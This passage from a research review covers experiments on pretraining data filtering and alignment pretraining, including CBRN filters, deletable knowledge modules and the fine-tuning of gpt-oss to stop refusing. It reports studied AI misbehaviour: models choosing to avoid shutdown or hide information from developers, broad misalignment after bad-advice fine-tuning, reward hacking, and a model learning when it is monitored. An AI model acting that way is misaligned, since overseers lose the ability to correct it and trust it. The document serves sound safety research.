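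*Alignment Pretraining*, the study that compared early and late training on documents about AI behaviour, also tested filtering. Its models had 6.9 billion parameters and closely followed the design of the biology experiment. A keyword filter removed about 9% of the web documents, including most that discussed AI and nearly all that portrayed it negatively. Two other models trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the total, and the AI chose well in one model's set and badly in the other's.

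The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One of the two was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or hiding information from developers. For 2,671 of these scenarios, the synthetic documents described similar situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

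| Pretraining data | Base model, matched scenarios | Base model, textbook scenarios | After post-training, matched scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Filtering changed the disposition by 14 points on the matched scenarios, but adding good examples changed it by 36 points. Doing both lowered the base model's rate to 4%.

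The unfiltered model's 45% is close to the 50% expected from choosing at random. This model also had the strongest tendency to pick an answer by its position. Because the researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, that tendency pushes its score towards 50%. Part of the gap between 45% and 31% may therefore come from differences in how the models handle multiple-choice questions, rather than from what the filter kept a model from learning about AI.

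#### How much survived further training

Post-training narrowed the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models from 14 points to 4, so about 30% of the filter's effect survived. The gap between the unfiltered model and the one with good examples narrowed from 36 points to 22, so about 60% of that effect survived. Fine-tuning the finished assistants on more than 700 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code left their rates of misaligned answers near post-training levels, so the change was fairly durable.

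The model trained on documents about AI behaving badly ended up better than the unfiltered one, at 27% compared with 35%. The researchers connect this with the finding that toxic pretraining data can make toxicity easier to train away. But models trained on such documents only in roughly the last tenth or the last hundredth of base training had rates of 45% or 46% after post-training, well above the unfiltered model's. Bad examples seem to help only if enough other training follows, and nobody has a good explanation for this.

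As a harder test, the researchers fine-tuned all four assistants on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned, giving alarming answers on unrelated subjects, and none of the pretraining mixtures consistently protected against this. The models that gave the fewest misaligned answers before this fine-tuning were as susceptible as the rest.

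#### Whether any capability changed

None of these results shows that a model lost a capability. A model can choose between two written actions without being able to carry out either, and the researchers say they measured propensities, not execution. When they checked their questions on GPT-5.2, a much stronger model from OpenAI, it chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A model's choices can therefore change almost completely while its weights stay the same. Nobody gave the 6.9-billion-parameter models the second instruction, so it is unknown whether the filtered one would have had more trouble following it.

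Filtering text about AI could still remove some dangerous knowledge. *Alignment Pretraining* gives the example of detailed writing on how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which might help a model tell when it is being watched. If O'Brien and colleagues are right about precise knowledge, a filter for such writing should work better than a filter for stories about evil robots. *Alignment Pretraining* did not test its models on this kind of knowledge.

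#### Later tests on larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* repeated part of the experiment in March 2026. The researchers trained copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model, on about 340 million tokens of the same synthetic documents, showing AI behaving either well or badly. They then trained these copies, and one that had skipped the documents, in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

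On the original two-option scenarios, the three models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. In more realistic conversations, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples behaved similarly on most tests, and both did at least as well as the model trained without the documents. On tasks where the models acted as agents, all three had about the same average score. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment may make the subject more prominent to a model, whether the examples are good or bad. The large effect in the original study may therefore be mostly limited to questions that resemble the documents.

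*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a similar limit with documents written to convince a model that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) is compatible with being well aligned. The documents were meant to let the model learn to hack without becoming misaligned in other ways. The model adopted the belief and kept it in debates and under hostile prompting, but it still became more widely misaligned. Prompts that presented hacking as acceptable while the model was learning to hack worked much better.

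OpenAI tested adding documents but not filtering them, so the evidence that removing text about AI makes a model behave better still comes mainly from the original comparison. The researchers could afford only one pretraining run of each kind for that comparison.

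## Filtering in models built by AI companies

The companies that train the largest models can afford far more pretraining runs than academic researchers, but they publish little about what they leave out of their training data. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, called them "incredibly secretive" in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), and attributed this to competition and worries about copyright. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published experiments on models whose data they had filtered. Anthropic compared filtered models with unfiltered ones without fine-tuning them. OpenAI fine-tuned a filtered model but had no unfiltered version to compare it with.

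### Anthropic's paired models

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from pretraining data. The researchers pretrained models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and the other on data without the documents that a classifier had scored as harmful. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples.

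They tried six ways of scoring documents. In one, they fine-tuned a small language model on labelled examples. In another, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet written rules and asked it to judge each document. A third compared two models' predictions. If a model specialised in harmful text finds document x much easier to predict than an ordinary model does, so that

log p_specialised(x) − log p_ordinary(x)

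is large, x probably resembles the harmful text. The cheapest method counted names from a list.

The researchers tested most of these methods on synthetic documents, which language models wrote by answering questions from WMDP (harmful) and the science parts of MMLU (harmless). Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The small fine-tuned model scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on the whole pretraining collection.

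A filter that scored well on synthetic documents did not always work well on real pretraining data. When the researchers added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second stage after the small model, the language model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. They chose to filter with the small model alone.

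#### A third of the score above chance

With this filter, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the share of above-chance performance that survived was

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

This is the source of Anthropic's headline 33% reduction. Each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points, so the true reduction could plausibly be from about 28% to 39%. If both models picked answers at random for the questions they couldn't answer, the unfiltered model could answer about 12% of the questions and the filtered model about 8%.

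The filter may have removed more knowledge than these figures suggest, because many WMDP questions are easy to guess. By Anthropic's measure, the strong filter that O'Brien and colleagues used cut the score on the full set of biology questions by only 46%, but the model trained with that filter scored at chance without the answer options. Chen and colleagues used only the multiple-choice form, so some of the remaining 5.8 points could also come from guessing. Even the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge. Anthropic describes the models as medium-sized but does not disclose their number of parameters or the share of the data that the filter removed.

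Other abilities held up well. At the chosen threshold, the researchers found no significant drop in science, general knowledge, mathematics, prose or code. For prose and code they used

score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without),

where perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A score of 1 means no change, and a 1% rise in perplexity gives 0.99. At other thresholds, the mathematics results went up and down without a clear pattern. The researchers seem to have picked the threshold after seeing how each one performed on these same tests, which would make the trade-off look somewhat better than it is.

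Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune the filtered models or probe their activations. They leave for future work the question of how much of the reduction an attacker could recover by fine-tuning. The two models in each pair differed only in their data, and the filtered one was not trained to hide answers, so the gap between them probably reflects missing knowledge. But the experiment does not show how much training would close that gap. The researchers preferred filtering to tags like those in PaLM 2 because a jailbreak might bring out what a model trained with tags has learned.

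#### Modules that the developer can delete

A later project did include a recovery test. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes work by AE Studio, a research partner, on GRAM, a method that builds on gradient routing. The researchers add extra neurons to every layer and assign a group of them to each sensitive subject, so that text on virology, for example, changes only the virology neurons. After training, the developer can delete any group or keep it for trusted users. With four subjects, one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

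After a deletion, the model did about as poorly on the subject as one trained on filtered data, and it resisted a small amount of adversarial fine-tuning about as well. A model treated with unlearning quickly regained the subject. These results held at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text. In the medical experiments, that measure was a poor guide to whether a model could answer questions. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

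### OpenAI's open-weight models

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) states that the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", using the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o. The card's description of pretraining does not specify how much data the filters removed or how they work.

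*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) also reports that OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half. This is a much weaker intervention than filtering, because a model trained on half the papers in a field will still encounter any fact that several of them mention.

#### A ceiling on misuse

Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated the risk of misuse by reporting how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues instead tried to find out how capable a skilled misuser could make gpt-oss-120b by retraining it. They assumed the misuser had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing, and trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

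Further training reduced the model's refusal rate to nearly zero without harming its general ability, so the refusals had come from a disposition that training could reverse. The released model scored zero on one set of long questions about biological threats because it refused them all, while the biology version scored higher than human experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement in biology partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability. The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused.

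OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with its own closed-weight o3 and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Gpt-oss often scored highest among the open-weight models in biology, but usually by a small margin. OpenAI concluded that releasing it would add at most a small amount to the capabilities already available. The other open-weight models did not get the same fine-tuning, so the study probably underestimates what they could do.

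#### Why the filter's contribution is unknown

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's o4-mini, which performs about as well on general tests. OpenAI had halved the biology data for gpt-oss-120b but had not made the same cut for o4-mini. If the cut had mattered, o4-mini should have done better in biology once both models had stopped refusing. It did not, and the researchers conclude that the cut had no substantial effect.

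That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the two models also differ in other ways. For any two models,

difference in score = effect of the filter + effect of everything else.

Suppose gpt-oss and the model it is compared with both score 60% on a biology test. The filter and the other differences between the models may have had no effect. Or the filter may have lowered gpt-oss's score by ten points while some advantage in its design or later training raised it by ten. The scores alone can't distinguish these cases. *Deep Ignorance* compared filtered and unfiltered twins, for which the effect of differences other than the filter was close to zero.

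The comparison also mainly concerns the halved datasets. Wallace and colleagues do not say that o4-mini was trained without the CBRN filters, so both models may have lacked the most hazardous documents. They suggest that an attacker might gain little from giving gpt-oss more biology text, but they acknowledge among their limitations that restoring the filtered documents might improve the model further.

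Comparing gpt-oss before and after fine-tuning doesn't isolate the filter's effect either. The gain in score combines fewer refusals, recovery of suppressed knowledge and relearning of filtered-out knowledge. On some of the biology tests, the models could also search the web, so a correct answer may not have come from the weights. Giving the same fine-tuning to an otherwise identical model trained without the filter would have shown whether the filter lowered the final score.

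Such a twin would have been expensive. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 processors, and the twin would have needed the same amount again. Training the smaller gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer hours.

### What the 2026 documents disclose

The documents that accompanied newer models contain even less about hazardous text. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the data passed through a processing pipeline, "including to reduce personal information", but doesn't mention weapons. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model credits better alignment partly to the composition of the pretraining data. It doesn't explain what changed, which could have been filtering, tags, extra documents about good behaviour or something else.

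European Union rules also prompted OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens and describes it as "filtered for quality and safety". OpenAI lists keyword rules and classifiers among the methods it may use against illegal content, but text that would help someone make a weapon isn't necessarily illegal. The summary doesn't report how much text OpenAI removed or any test of whether harmful capabilities can be recovered. It is compatible with removing 0.01% of the text (at least a billion tokens) or 8% (at least 800 billion).

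Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026) list "deduplication and classification" among its methods of cleaning and filtering data. Anthropic used the same phrase for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Classification could mean a filter for weapons text like the one Chen and colleagues built, or only a filter for spam and poor writing.

The table covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. None of this is evidence about Google DeepMind, Meta or the Chinese developers of open-weight models, whose practices may be quite different.

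| Source | Hazardous subject named | Amount removed | Comparison without the filter | Fine-tuning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | CBRN weapons | Not given | Yes | No |
| Wallace and colleagues, on gpt-oss | CBRN, mainly biology | Not given for the filter; several biology datasets halved | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, on GPT-6 Astra's training content | None | Not given | No | No |
| Anthropic, on training data for the Claude 5.5 models | None | Not given | No | No |

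### Claims of inability and claims of control

A developer who argues that a model is safe because it lacks a harmful capability has to show that the model still fails at harmful tasks after strong fine-tuning, but doesn't have to show why it fails. OpenAI could therefore argue that gpt-oss was below its capability threshold without knowing what the filter had contributed. A comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data matters for the separate claim that filtering keeps such a model safe and would do so again in the next one.

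The gpt-oss study is a fairly strong argument from inability for its time. OpenAI used its own best training methods and asked outside experts to criticise the work. The experts made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and that better tools might have raised the scores. They also justified the release partly by pointing out that similar open-weight models already existed. They warn that a series of releases could together reach a dangerous level even if each added only a little.

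Anthropic treats all three of its current Claude 5.5 models, including the small Haiku, as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make known chemical or biological weapons. This is partly a precaution, so it doesn't prove that any filtering failed. But it means that Anthropic relies on measures around the model, which Clymer and colleagues would class as control, rather than on a claim that the model is unable to help. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the stricter protections adopted for Claude Opus 4, matches each deployment requirement to particular measures. These include classifiers that screen questions and answers, monitoring, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and exemptions for vetted users, but not pretraining filters.

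Anthropic takes the same approach with its most capable models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards in Fable that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic would have little reason to add these safeguards if the shared model could not do those tasks. Fable's limits are therefore best understood as suppression, backed by the company's control of the weights.

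Anthropic still argues that its models fall short of a higher threshold, which covers help with developing new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For the Claude 5.5 models, it bases this argument on test results, such as Sonnet's difficulty with long, open-ended research tasks, and not on anything it left out of the training data. Its models may be getting closer to the threshold. Anthropic judged that the earlier Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called the decision much less clear than for previous models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.
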